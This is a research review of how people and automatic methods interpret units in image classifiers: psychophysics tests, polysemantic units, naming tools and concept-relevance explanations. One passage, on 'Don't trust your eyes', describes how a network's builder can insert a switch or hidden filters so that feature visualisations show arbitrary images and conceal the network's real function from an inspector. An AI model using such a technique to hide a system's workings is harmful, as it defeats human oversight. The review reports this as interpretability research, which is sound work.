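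The units came from InceptionV1, and the reference images were either ImageNet photographs or feature visualisations. The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with feature visualisations, and were close to chance with no reference images. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline.

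Participants did almost as well on randomly chosen units as on units picked for being easy to interpret, which matters because published examples are often hand-picked. A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between people who knew about such networks and people who didn't. When participants saw just one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, scores fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for feature visualisations.

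### What a high score shows

A high score shows that a unit's strongly activating images contain something visible that its weakly activating images lack. Participants don't have to name it, and it can differ from image to image. If the nine reference images for a cat-and-car unit include both cats and cars, a participant only has to match a new photograph of a car to one of the reference cars.

A rough calculation shows how little mixing may affect the score. Suppose a unit has $k$ unrelated triggers that are equally common among its top images, and the nine references and the new photograph are random draws from those images. The chance that none of the references shows the trigger in the new photograph is $(1-1/k)^9$. If participants always recognise a trigger they have seen and guess otherwise, their expected score is

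$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^9$$

This gives 99.9% for a unit with two triggers, 93% for one with five and 81% for one with ten. Real participants also make mistakes on units with a single trigger, so these figures don't predict their actual scores. But they suggest that the test hardly distinguishes a cat-and-car unit from a pure cat unit, and that only units with many triggers should score much lower.

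The test also provides little evidence about weaker responses, because both new photographs come from the extremes. Borowski and colleagues chose extreme photographs to find out how well people can do at best. They mention the criticism that such images may not show features that bring a unit to, say, 70% of its maximum.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Cue-mixing units pose a different problem, because if nearly all of a unit's top images show a fish in someone's hands, a participant can pick the right photograph without knowing whether the unit responds to the fish, the hands or both. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates an InceptionV1 unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part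 of it. One copy has the square where it lowers the activation most, and the other has it where it lowers the activation least. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more.

Fifty online participants took part in each of five versions of the test. One version had no reference images. The others had photographs, feature visualisations, a mixture of the two, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch.

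Participants scored 60% without references and about 66% to 68% with them, whichever kind they saw. So most of their advantage over chance came from the photograph itself, probably because covering something prominent is more likely to lower a unit's activation than covering a patch of sky.

People did no better with feature visualisation than with photographs, even though it is meant to separate a cause from what usually appears with it. The blurred photographs didn't raise the score either, even though they point directly to the important patch.

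The gap between 92% in the first experiment and about 67% in this one suggests that people can tell which photographs a unit responds to much better than which part of a photograph matters. Some of the gap must come from the task, since the two copies show the same scene and a square may cover only part of a trigger. Using online participants is a less likely reason, because Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison online and again found photographs more helpful. They chose units at random and did not separately examine units known to mix cues, so the experiment can't show whether those units are especially hard.

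### Do larger networks have more readable units?

If units are mixed because a network has too few units, larger networks might have units that are easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel gave this as one reason for testing the effect of scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They compared nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others first trained on 400 million captioned images. They used the two-image task on 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed all their checks.

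With photographs as references, participants scored about 80% for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. They scored no higher for any network than for the oldest, InceptionV1 (called GoogLeNet in the study), and slightly lower for the newer, more accurate ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B. Feature visualisations were again less helpful than photographs for every network Zimmermann and colleagues tested them on.

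This is good evidence that larger networks are not automatically easier to interpret, but much weaker evidence about mixing. By the calculation above, a network could go from two triggers per unit to one without a noticeable change in its score. Larger networks may also use their extra units to store more features.

In most of the networks, a layer's depth was only weakly related to how readable its units were. The exceptions were two networks trained with CLIP on captioned images, whose later layers were clearly more readable than their early ones. If mixing increased with depth and people found mixed units much harder to read, later layers should generally have been less readable.

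### Below the highest activations

Zimmermann and colleagues also made the task harder for two networks, ResNet-50 and its CLIP-trained version. The reference images still came from the extremes of the unit's activations, but the new photographs were less extreme. In the mildest case, they came from the 99th percentile, so 1% of images activated the unit more strongly. Even then, scores dropped sharply, and they fell almost to chance when the references were feature visualisations. Scores with photographs as references fell further when the new images came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

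An activation at the 99th percentile can be far below the maximum. For the late ResNet-50 unit in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, the 99th-percentile activation was less than half that of any image in the top 0.01%. So a description based on the top images may fail on images whose weaker activations still contribute to the class scores.

A drop in scores doesn't prove that other triggers appear at lower activations. A unit that responds only to dogs may respond moderately to a small or half-hidden dog, which people would find harder to match. The two photographs also differ less in activation, which makes the choice harder for people even when the unit has only one meaning.

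Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the test had become unfair because moderate and extreme images might produce different kinds of response. They found that activations have a single peak and taper off smoothly, which they took as a sign that the unit behaves the same way throughout. But a smooth distribution doesn't show that the images have the same content. If cats and cars both produce a wide range of activations, with cars usually lower, the combined distribution can still have one peak. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* did find different concepts at different activation levels in many units.

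The units people interpreted best in the easy task were not reliably the ones they interpreted best in the harder versions. Selecting units for an explanation by how clear their top images look may therefore produce a set whose usual behaviour is no clearer than that of the other units.

### Single units and combinations of units

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, come closest to testing whether mixing makes units harder to read. They compared 80 ResNet-50 units with directions, which are weighted combinations of units, derived from the images that activated each unit. For each unit, they collected the 300 images that activated it most and arranged the layer's activations for those images in a matrix $A$, with one row per image. They then approximated the matrix as

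$$A \approx Z D^\top$$

with no negative numbers in $Z$ or $D$. Each of the ten columns of $D$ is a direction, and $Z$ gives the strength of each direction in each image. The researchers kept the direction that was most often the strongest, and participants did the two-image task with either the unit or the direction.

They ran three versions of the experiment. In the second, they tried to match the weakly activating images to the strongly activating ones by category. In the third, they combined photographs with feature visualisations. The table shows the percentage of correct choices among the 393 participants who passed the checks, about 130 in each version.

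| Experiment | Single units | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| Weakly activating images matched by category | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| Photographs and feature visualisations | 74.1 | 80.0 |

Directions did better in all three experiments, and their advantage grew with layer depth. This is what one would expect if units in later layers combined several features and the directions separated them. But nobody sorted the units into mixed and unmixed, so the experiments can't show that the mixed units caused the difference.

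The way the researchers chose the directions also favours the directions over the units. If a unit's top images include both cats and cars, the most frequent direction may represent only cats. Participants will then score higher on the direction because its images look more alike, but the direction leaves out the unit's response to cars. In that case, the higher score shows that part of a unit's response can be easier to interpret than the whole.

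Colin and colleagues also set each unit or direction to zero and measured how much the class score fell. It fell more for directions than for single units in all but the first of the network's four blocks. They take this to mean that the network relies more on directions. But a direction usually involves many units, so removing it may simply remove more of the layer's activation.

They cautiously describe the task as measuring how visually ambiguous a unit's images are, since people may group images correctly without being able to explain what the images share or what makes the unit respond. A score for visual ambiguity is still useful for mixed units, because unrelated triggers are one source of ambiguity.

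### Ruling out the wrong image

Participants can also succeed by elimination. In one example from Colin and colleagues, the weakly activating images show monkeys, and it is hard to say what the strongly activating ones have in common. If one of the new photographs also shows a monkey, the participant can reject it and get the right answer without knowing what the unit responds to.

In the second experiment, the researchers matched the images by category. Scores for units in the last block of the network fell sharply compared with the first experiment. Late units often respond to particular classes, so their weakly activating images usually show different things, which makes elimination easier without matching. However, the overall difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant, and for many units the researchers could match the images only by broad category.

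Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured the effect of elimination more directly. They replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which show almost nothing about what it prefers. If the task required understanding the unit, participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

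In the 2023 study, the ordinary scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the vision transformer. After subtracting the new baselines, Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses, with the transformer ahead. But that result depends on the method of correction. Elimination alone leaves a gap of 40 points below a perfect score for ResNet-50 and about 46 for the transformer, and the ordinary scores close roughly 57% of that gap for both networks. So the control shows that the raw scores are inflated by different amounts, but it doesn't establish which network is easier to read.

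### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues then replaced the two-image choice with two tasks that participants could not answer by ruling out a wrong image. Participants saw a feature visualisation, nine photographs and heat maps showing where the feature was active. They either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, or wrote a short description and rated their confidence.

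The study covers six vision transformers. Two learned from labelled images, and the other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that people adapt to many tasks. Of these, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. The features came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to represent a layer's activations using a few features from a large set. Colin and colleagues used them to avoid polysemantic units, so their results are not about raw units.

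To score a click, let $p$ be its rank on the heat map, from 0 for the least active position to 1 for the most active, and let $p_\mu$ be the rank of the map's average value. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A click on a position of average activity scores 0.5, and a click on the peak scores 1. "Plausibility" is how closely CLIP matches a description to image patches where the feature is most active, and mismatched pairs average 0.19. "Agreement" is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a language model. The table gives median scores from 377 participants, with click scores out of 100, and their average confidence out of 5.

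| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of about the same size, on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on clicks and agreement, so confidence is a poor substitute for testing whether people understand a feature.

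The way clicks are scored doesn't seem to explain ViT-B's lead. A random click scores $0.75-0.5p_\mu$ on average, which is exactly 0.5 only if the average activity is also the median. When activity is concentrated in a small area, $p_\mu$ is higher and a click of the same rank scores lower. Since ViT-B's features tend to be more concentrated, the formula probably lowers its scores slightly.

A more serious concern is that participants can click the most prominent object without understanding the feature. This probably happened to some extent, since the 2021 participants scored 60% without references. It would favour models whose features usually lie on the main object, and training on class labels may well encourage such features. A weakness of the plausibility measure is that it relies on CLIP, one of the six models compared, though the researchers got similar results with six other networks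 of the same kind.

Across the six models, the scores correlated strongly with how concentrated the features' activity was (a rank correlation of 0.91 for clicks), though six models are few for a correlation. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models have more features that blend an object with the surrounding scene, which would resemble cue-mixing features. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between concentrated activity and readability in single units. The results may differ partly because a small active area is easier to point at, whereas the two-image task doesn't require people to locate anything.

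Neither task identifies mixed features reliably. If a feature responds to cats and cars and the new photograph shows a car, a participant who has seen cars in the references will click the right place. Agreement between participants' written answers is a better indicator, because it should fall if some people write "cats" and others write "cars". But if everyone writes "cats and cars", agreement will be high even though the feature is mixed.

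### Visual and semantic properties

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, had experts rate what a layer as a whole represents. They used 4.7 million existing human choices from a task in which people see three objects and choose the odd one out. For VGG-16, they simulated this choice by comparing the penultimate-layer activations of three images. They treated the two images with the largest dot product as the most similar pair and the third as the odd one out.

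The researchers used each set of choices to compute a small number of dimensions that predict those choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network. A dimension is a property that objects have to varying degrees, such as being food or round. Two experts who didn't know which dimensions came from the network judged whether each was visual, semantic (about what kind of thing an object is), both or unclear. They agreed on 82% of the judgements, and a third person settled the rest.

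Most of the human dimensions were semantic. The network had a larger share of dimensions that were visual or that combined visual and semantic properties, such as "green and organic". The four other networks in the comparison showed the same tendency. A dimension that combines both properties is not the same as a mixed unit, since green plants are a coherent category. But the result may explain why some units look polysemantic to people. If a network groups things largely by appearance, a person looking for one kind of object will see unrelated things, as with the unit that responds to dog fur and a spoon.

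The experts also judged whether each dimension reflected one concept, several concepts or nothing they could interpret, and agreed 90% of the time. Overall, they found the network's dimensions harder to interpret than the human ones.

The study also includes an example of how top images can mislead. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals and closely matched a human dimension for animals. But when Mahner and colleagues looked for images on which the two disagreed, they found that the network's dimension was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and some natural objects. Cages may score high because they often appear with animals, and mesh because it looks like a cage.

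The standard checks had not revealed anything like this. Heat maps and synthesised images had agreed with the labels people gave across the dimensions the researchers examined. Only a comparison with human judgements revealed the cages, because it singled out images where the label "animal" was wrong.

### Replacing people with automatic scores

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost around $25,000. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, therefore tried to replace participants with LPIPS, a measure of image similarity designed to match human judgements. LPIPS compares how a separate network responds to two images.

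Their simulated participant compares each new photograph with the nine strongly activating references and takes the highest similarity:

$$\text{sim}(x)=\max_{k=1,\dots,9}\text{sim}(x,x_k)$$

The method then picks the photograph with the higher value. Klindt and colleagues compared its choices with those of people in the 2023 study, and the AUC reached 0.71 for early layers of ResNet-50 (guessing would give 0.5). Agreement was weaker in later layers, where units more often respond to kinds of object that vary in appearance, so the method is least reliable for the units that matter most when explaining a decision.

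The formula takes the highest similarity, so the simulated participant can pass in the same way as a person. A new car photograph only has to resemble one reference car, even if the other eight references show cats. Klindt and colleagues mainly measured readability with another score, the average similarity between all pairs of a unit's top five images. If three show cats and two show cars, six of the ten pairs compare a cat with a car, which lowers the average. This score should detect mixing better than the task it is meant to stand in for, but it still uses only the top images.

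AI systems can also rate images directly. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, rated images generated by three methods for 100 features of DINOv3. The scale ran from 1 to 4, with higher scores for a clearer shared concept. People gave the three methods average scores of 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92. GPT-5.4's averages were similar, at 2.09, 2.14 and 2.90, while Gemini's were 2.57, 1.90 and 3.09. Both models, like people, scored the third method highest, but Gemini's averages for the first two methods differed by 0.67, compared with 0.03 for people. Averages over 100 features can't show whether an AI model agrees with people about any particular feature.

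Colin and colleagues report that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) later scored units automatically by the similarity of their images and found that the scores correlated with human results. Differences between networks came mainly from a small group of very hard-to-read units, which Colin and colleagues link to superposition. This fits the calculation for the two-image task, in which the score barely drops for units with two triggers but drops a good deal for units with ten. A network's average score may therefore be a poor guide to how many of its units are mixed, and people may find many of the mixed units easy to read.

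## What goes wrong when a decision is explained by naming the concepts behind it?

People often understand a mixed unit well enough to predict which photographs will activate it. To explain a particular decision, they also need to know which of the unit's triggers was in the photograph. Concept-based explanations, which name or show the concepts that contributed to a decision, often leave this out.

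### From contributions to names

A simple explanation of this kind uses the contributions $w_{ci}a_i$ from the penultimate layer, which add up to the class score apart from an offset. There are four steps:

1. Record every unit's activation for the photograph.
2. Multiply each activation by the unit's weight to the winning class.
3. Sort the units by the result and keep the top few.
4. Replace each unit with a name, or with images that activate it strongly.

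Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "sports car", and three units supply nearly all of the score. The numbers here are invented.

| What the unit responds to | Its name | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat faces and fronts of cars | "cat face" | 5.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Wheels | "wheel" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Asphalt | "road" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The explanation then attributes half of the score to a cat face, although the photograph contains no cat. Steps 1 to 3 are exact, and the error comes entirely from step 4, which describes the unit by its response to other images.

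Renaming the unit "front of a car" would correct this explanation but make the explanations for photographs of cats wrong. "Cat face or front of a car" would be true in both cases, but the reader would have to look at the photograph to see which one applied, and still couldn't tell if it showed a cat sitting on a car.

In networks that average each activation map, the contribution can at least be divided by position:

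$$w_{ci}a_i = \frac{w_{ci}}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} A_i(p)$$

Here $A_i(p)$ is the value of the unit's map at position $p$, and $P$ is the number of positions. Adding up the values over the cat and, separately, those over the car shows roughly how much each contributed. The split is only rough because each position in a late layer depends on a large part of the photograph.

The ranking in step 3 can also mislead. A classifier chooses a class because its score is higher than the others, and the difference between two scores is

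$$s_c - s_k = \sum_i (w_{ci}-w_{ki})\,a_i + (b_c-b_k)$$

If the cat-and-car unit also has a weight of 0.8 to "minivan", it adds 4.0 to both scores. It is then the largest contributor to the "sports car" score but doesn't help explain why the classifier scored "sports car" higher than "minivan".

A misleading name can also make a wrong answer look justified. This would happen if an explanation of the pasted-igloo picture from Mu and Andreas called the unit involved a "clean-room detector".

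### Where the evidence lies and what the network took it for

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, colours each part of a photograph according to how much that part affected the class score, without naming any concepts. For the sports car, it would probably highlight the bonnet, which is correct but incomplete.

Attribution maps show which regions of an image influenced a decision, but one region can supply several kinds of evidence. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that estimates people's ages from their faces. The maps highlighted the eyes of all three people in the example, though the network had placed them in different age groups. Looking at the units involved suggested different reasons, such as large irises and round eyes for a young child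 and heavy wrinkles for someone over 60.

Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), makes a separate map for each unit. It builds on an older method that starts with the class score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. Each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$, called its relevance, among the units $i$ that fed into it, in proportion to what they supplied:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ji}\,a_i}{\sum_k w_{jk}\,a_k}\,R_j$$

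The weight $w_{ji}$ connects unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer. A unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives. In the step from the class score to the penultimate layer, $R_j$ is $s_c$. If there is no offset, the denominator is also $s_c$, so each unit receives exactly $w_{ci}a_i$. In earlier layers, the shares depend on this rule for dividing relevance, so they are less certain than the contributions in the last step.

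CRP filters this process by setting the relevance of every channel but one to zero at a chosen layer, then continuing back to the pixels. The resulting map shows which parts of the photograph contributed to the decision through that channel, and the sum of its values gives the channel's total contribution.

To show what the channel responds to, Achtibat and colleagues choose the dataset images in which it was most relevant to a prediction, rather than the images that activate it most. They can do this separately for each class, which should help with mixed units. For the sports car, the cat-and-car unit would be illustrated with pictures of cars, because those are the images in which it supports "sports car".

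One example of concept relevance propagation (CRP) uses a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary attribution map highlighted the bird's head, especially a black eye and a red stripe, but didn't show whether colour or shape mattered, or how the head compared with the feathers. With CRP, the largest contribution came from channels for dotted texture on the bird's body. A channel for red spots was relevant at the head and, to a lesser extent, at a red stripe in the tail. The researchers acknowledge that names such as "red spot" are their own interpretation of the example images.

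CRP can also trace a unit's response to units in earlier layers, which is useful for cue-mixing units. One channel in VGG-16 responds to animals on branches. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, the channel's relevance came from lower channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces, colourful feathers and threads. A one-word name such as "bird" would have left out the branch's contribution to the channel's response.

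### One filter for watermarks, whiskers and webs

The study's clearest case of a mixed unit is channel 361 in a late layer of another VGG-16. Achtibat and colleagues found it while examining a photograph of a safe, where the attribution map highlighted a horizontal band containing a watermark. The channel's top-activating images suggested that it detected white strokes. Images chosen by relevance showed more specifically that the network used it for white strokes in written characters.

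They then searched for other classes in which the channel mattered. Photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, some hard to see, and the channel helped the network label those photographs correctly. It also helped with pumas and spider webs, where it responded to whiskers and threads.

The name "watermark" would therefore describe what the channel detects in a safe but not in a puma. "Thin white lines" would cover both, but it would hide that the network recognises some safes partly by text laid over the picture. Calling the channel "watermark" might also lead somebody to delete it, which could make the classifier worse at recognising pumas, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest that a correction for particular classes might be better.

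They also tested how much the watermark mattered by setting the 20 most relevant channels in that region to zero, one after another. The channels had helped the prediction but weren't decisive, so the network must have had other evidence for the safe. A list of the top contributors shows what supported the answer, but not whether the answer would have been the same without it.

### Active units that count against the answer

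The size of an activation doesn't show how the network used it. Achtibat and colleagues compared four channels that all respond to buttons or keys. On a photograph of a remote control, all four were active in partly overlapping places. Two channels for round buttons supported "remote control", while a channel for the layout of a computer keyboard counted against it. The fourth channel was active but had no relevance. For a laptop, the signs of the relevance scores were almost reversed.

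If all four channels were called "buttons", an explanation based on activations would give the same reason for both answers, even though the network chose between them using differences between kinds of button. Some differences that seem minor to the person naming the units may still affect the network's answer. The fourth channel was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard", so it wasn't redundant either.

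### Letting a program choose the name

Naming thousands of units by hand is slow, and several programs now do it automatically. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, describe one called Describe-and-Dissect. It needs no fixed list of concepts and works as follows:

1. Find the images that activate the unit most, including crops of the regions where it is active.
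2. Have an image-captioning model describe each one.
3. Have a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, propose five short descriptions of what most of the captions have in common.
4. Generate ten new images from each description with Stable Diffusion, an image generator.
5. Feed these images to the classifier and choose a description, favouring those whose images activate the unit strongly and resemble its original top images.

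The last two steps are meant to distinguish what a unit responds to from what appears alongside it. If a unit responds to the hands in photographs of tench, pictures of hands without fish should activate it. This test only helps if "hands" is among the five proposals.

Step 3 is a problem for mixed units because it summarizes what most of the captions share. If seven captions mention cats and three mention cars, the summary is likely to leave out the cars. If the captions are evenly divided, a summary that fits them all has to be very general. Bai and colleagues report an example of this second failure, where a polysemantic or uninterpretable unit was named "patterned items". Such a name is hard to prove wrong, but it doesn't help explain a decision.

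One version of the method gives a unit several names. It keeps the best few descriptions and drops any whose CLIP similarity to a better one is above 0.81. One unit received names for polka dots, metal textures and a mainly black-and-white appearance. Another received names for interior elements and for their black-and-white colouring. These examples mostly add detail about appearance, so they are weak evidence that the method can separate triggers as different as cats and cars. All the names also come from the same summaries, so a trigger missing from the summaries can't appear in any of the names.

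The single names did well in a test with online workers. For each of 800 units from four layers of a ResNet-50, three workers saw the ten images that activated the unit most and rated how well names from four methods fitted. Describe-and-Dissect's names averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.67 for the next-best method and 3.14 for *Network Dissection*. Workers chose the Describe-and-Dissect name as the best of the four about half the time.

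The rating shows only that a name fits those ten images. Bai and colleagues concede that ignoring weaker activations may give an incomplete picture, and that polysemantic units remain a problem for theirs and other methods.

Comparing names with human descriptions isn't a reliable check either. Bai and colleagues compared names with descriptions that people had written for individual units, and found that calling every unit "depictions" matched the descriptions better than the names from any method did. They attribute this to noise and to disagreement among the people who wrote them, which favours vague wording.

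### When the synthesised picture misleads

An explanation can show a unit's feature visualisation instead of describing the unit in words. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) investigated whether such images reliably show how a unit responds to photographs.

They first built networks in which the two had nothing to do with each other. A photograph looks very different from the noisy images that appear while a visualisation is being optimised, and a small added classifier could tell them apart with 99.5% accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues used it as a switch inside InceptionV1, so that a unit behaved like this:

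$$A(x)=\begin{cases}F(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a photograph}\\ D(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a visualisation}\end{cases}$$

Here $F$ is the unit's original response, and $D$ is any response the researchers chose. They could make the visualisation show the *Mona Lisa*, or give each class unit the visualisation of a different class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

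Something similar worked in a ResNet-50 without a switch. The added filters stay at zero for photographs and become active only at the extreme activations that optimisation reaches. With them, all 512 units in one layer had nearly the same visualisation, and accuracy didn't change. Someone who trained a network could therefore hide what it does from an outside inspector who relies on these images.

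Ordinary networks don't contain such traps, so Geirhos and colleagues also looked at an unmodified InceptionV1. They compared the activations produced by a visualisation of a class with those produced by photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, these activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes, such as crocodiles and flowers. They became more similar only in the last third.

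This suggests that the network reaches a high score for the synthetic image through different intermediate steps than it uses for photographs, but it doesn't prove that the image shows the wrong thing. Early layers respond to colours and textures, which are unusual in synthetic images, so we should expect some difference in those layers even if the image shows a recognisable crocodile. But a person who uses the visualisation to work out how the network processes photographs may be looking at the wrong steps.

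Unmodified networks also contain channels that no training photograph activates. Geirhos and colleagues found 156 of these in ResNet-50, or 0.69% of its channels. Visualisations of these channels look as rich in patterns as those of other channels, although the channels play no part in classifying the training photographs. The researchers point out that a unit's function also depends on what later layers do with its output, which a visualisation does not show. *Network Dissection* does not account for this either.

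### Why a peak can't reveal a second trigger

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what these images can guarantee to somebody predicting a unit's activation for a new image $x$. The limit holds even if feature visualisation works perfectly, meaning that it finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations for a unit $f$ and reports both values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$.

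Always guessing the midpoint gives an error no larger than half the range:

$$\left|f(x)-\frac{f_{\max}+f_{\min}}{2}\right| \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

According to the theorem, no method of predicting a unit's activation from the two images can guarantee an error of less than half the range for neural networks in general. For any such method and any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two images and the same two values for which the method is wrong by at least that much on some input. No method can guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, either.

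One unit might respond only to cats, while a mixed unit responds to cats with activations up to 10 and to cars with activations up to 9.9. Both could have the same cat picture as their peak and the same blank picture as their minimum, so the visualisation would not show that the mixed unit also responds to cars.

Strong assumptions about the unit help little. The negative result still holds if the user knows that the function is made of linear pieces, as in a ReLU network, or that it always rises or always falls as each input increases. The user can predict the activation exactly if it is constant or a straight-line function of a single input number, but no image classifier is that simple.

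However, the theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so people can still do much better than chance with feature visualisations, as they did in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues. Trained networks are a small and probably well-behaved subset of all possible functions, and people can draw on what they already know about the contents of photographs. Optimising several different images for a unit should also reveal more than optimising one, though a few more images can't rule out a trigger that none of them shows.

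Geirhos and colleagues say they don't regard feature visualisation as a dead end. They found early evidence that people can interpret a unit more easily if the optimisation begins along a nearly straight path. The rank correlation between the amount of turning and human scores was −0.36. They suggest designing networks with simpler units to make the images more dependable.

### Does the network have concepts to name?

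A more basic objection to all these methods is that they assume a network uses concepts people can name, when it can classify well without them. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* that training a vision model for accuracy doesn't force it to learn concepts that people understand.

High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a unit represents "wheel" or "whisker". If a unit detects a visual pattern that people have no word for, even the best available name will be partly wrong. A mixed unit may be detecting a single pattern of this kind, found in things that we put in different categories.

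The reply is that many units are readable enough to be useful, even though training doesn't force them to be. Bai and colleagues tested this on the last block of ResNet-50, using classes from other datasets. For each class, they took the unit whose name was closest to the class name and used its activation alone as a detector. The AUC was between 0.70 and 0.74 on three datasets, where guessing would give 0.5. The names are therefore informative, but detectors of this quality make many mistakes.

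They also argue that readable units contribute more to a network's accuracy. In a network that processes aerial photographs, they removed units whose names didn't resemble the name of any other unit in the layer. When they removed about half the units in a late layer this way and kept the final classifier fixed, accuracy fell from 71.6% to 56.0%. Removing units at random lowered it to 49.5%. But a unit could be the only one of its kind and still be perfectly readable, so the result may show only that removing units with unusual names reduces accuracy less than removing others.

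Another of their experiments shows that a unit's name can have little to do with its role. They named the units of a ResNet-50 that classifies satellite images into ten types of land. In the last block, 42% of the units received names related to fishing. Removing all of these units did not change the accuracy for any class.

The odd names probably come from the images used to find them, which included ImageNet and Broden photographs as well as satellite images. Units may have responded to fishing scenes in the photographs and to nothing in the satellite images. Removing the 30% of units named "pink" or "purple", by contrast, cut the average accuracy from 95.3% to 24.3%. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on colours irrelevant to the task. The drop shows that these units matter, but in satellite images they may respond to something other than pink or purple.

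The objection and the reply are compatible. We can't assume that every important unit has a human meaning, but the evidence of readable units shows that looking for meanings is often worthwhile. When a unit's name is used to explain a decision, the name must hold for the kind of picture the classifier is judging, and the fishing example shows that it may not.

### Do concept explanations help people catch a bad reason?

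Achtibat and colleagues tested whether their explanations help people notice that a classifier relies on something irrelevant. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Online participants saw explanations of decisions on pictures with the border and judged whether the border had affected the decision. Each explanation method had its own group of 25 participants. The table shows the results for CRP and two kinds of saliency map.

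| Explanation | Noticed the border when the classifier used it | Correctly said that the border had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP was clearly the most helpful, but its users still said the border mattered in 27% of the cases where it had no effect. Participants' own impressions were a poor guide to how much an explanation helped them. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, but did little better than chance. CRP was rated lowest for clarity, perhaps because it gives people more to look at.

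The participants knew what flaw to look for, so their task was easier than finding an unknown one. A black border is also a single, easily described cue in a fixed place. The study doesn't show whether people would do as well if the relevant channel responded to watermarks in some pictures and whiskers in others.

In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) tested a situation closer to mixed units, where the example images don't quite match the picture being explained. Such a mismatch can be harmless. If a system judges that a person walking on railway tracks is in danger, example images of people standing, sitting and walking on tracks would suggest it has learned that being on the tracks is what matters, while examples of people walking in various places would suggest it hasn't.

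Thirty-three participants judged 60 decisions by what they believed was an AI that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. There was no real AI, and Müller assembled the explanations by hand to control the mismatch. Each explanation consisted of five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had detected in the highlighted part of the scene. Participants rated how well the AI had performed from 0 to 100. The examples in the table are for a person walking on the tracks.

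| Kind of explanation | What the five snippets show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People on tracks, doing various things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking, on or away from tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People with similar clothing | 31.9 |

Müller expected participants to rate the generalisations as highly as the precise explanations and higher than the wrong actions. Instead, they rated generalisations lower than precise explanations and no differently from wrong actions. They objected strongly when the snippets ignored where people were in relation to the tracks.

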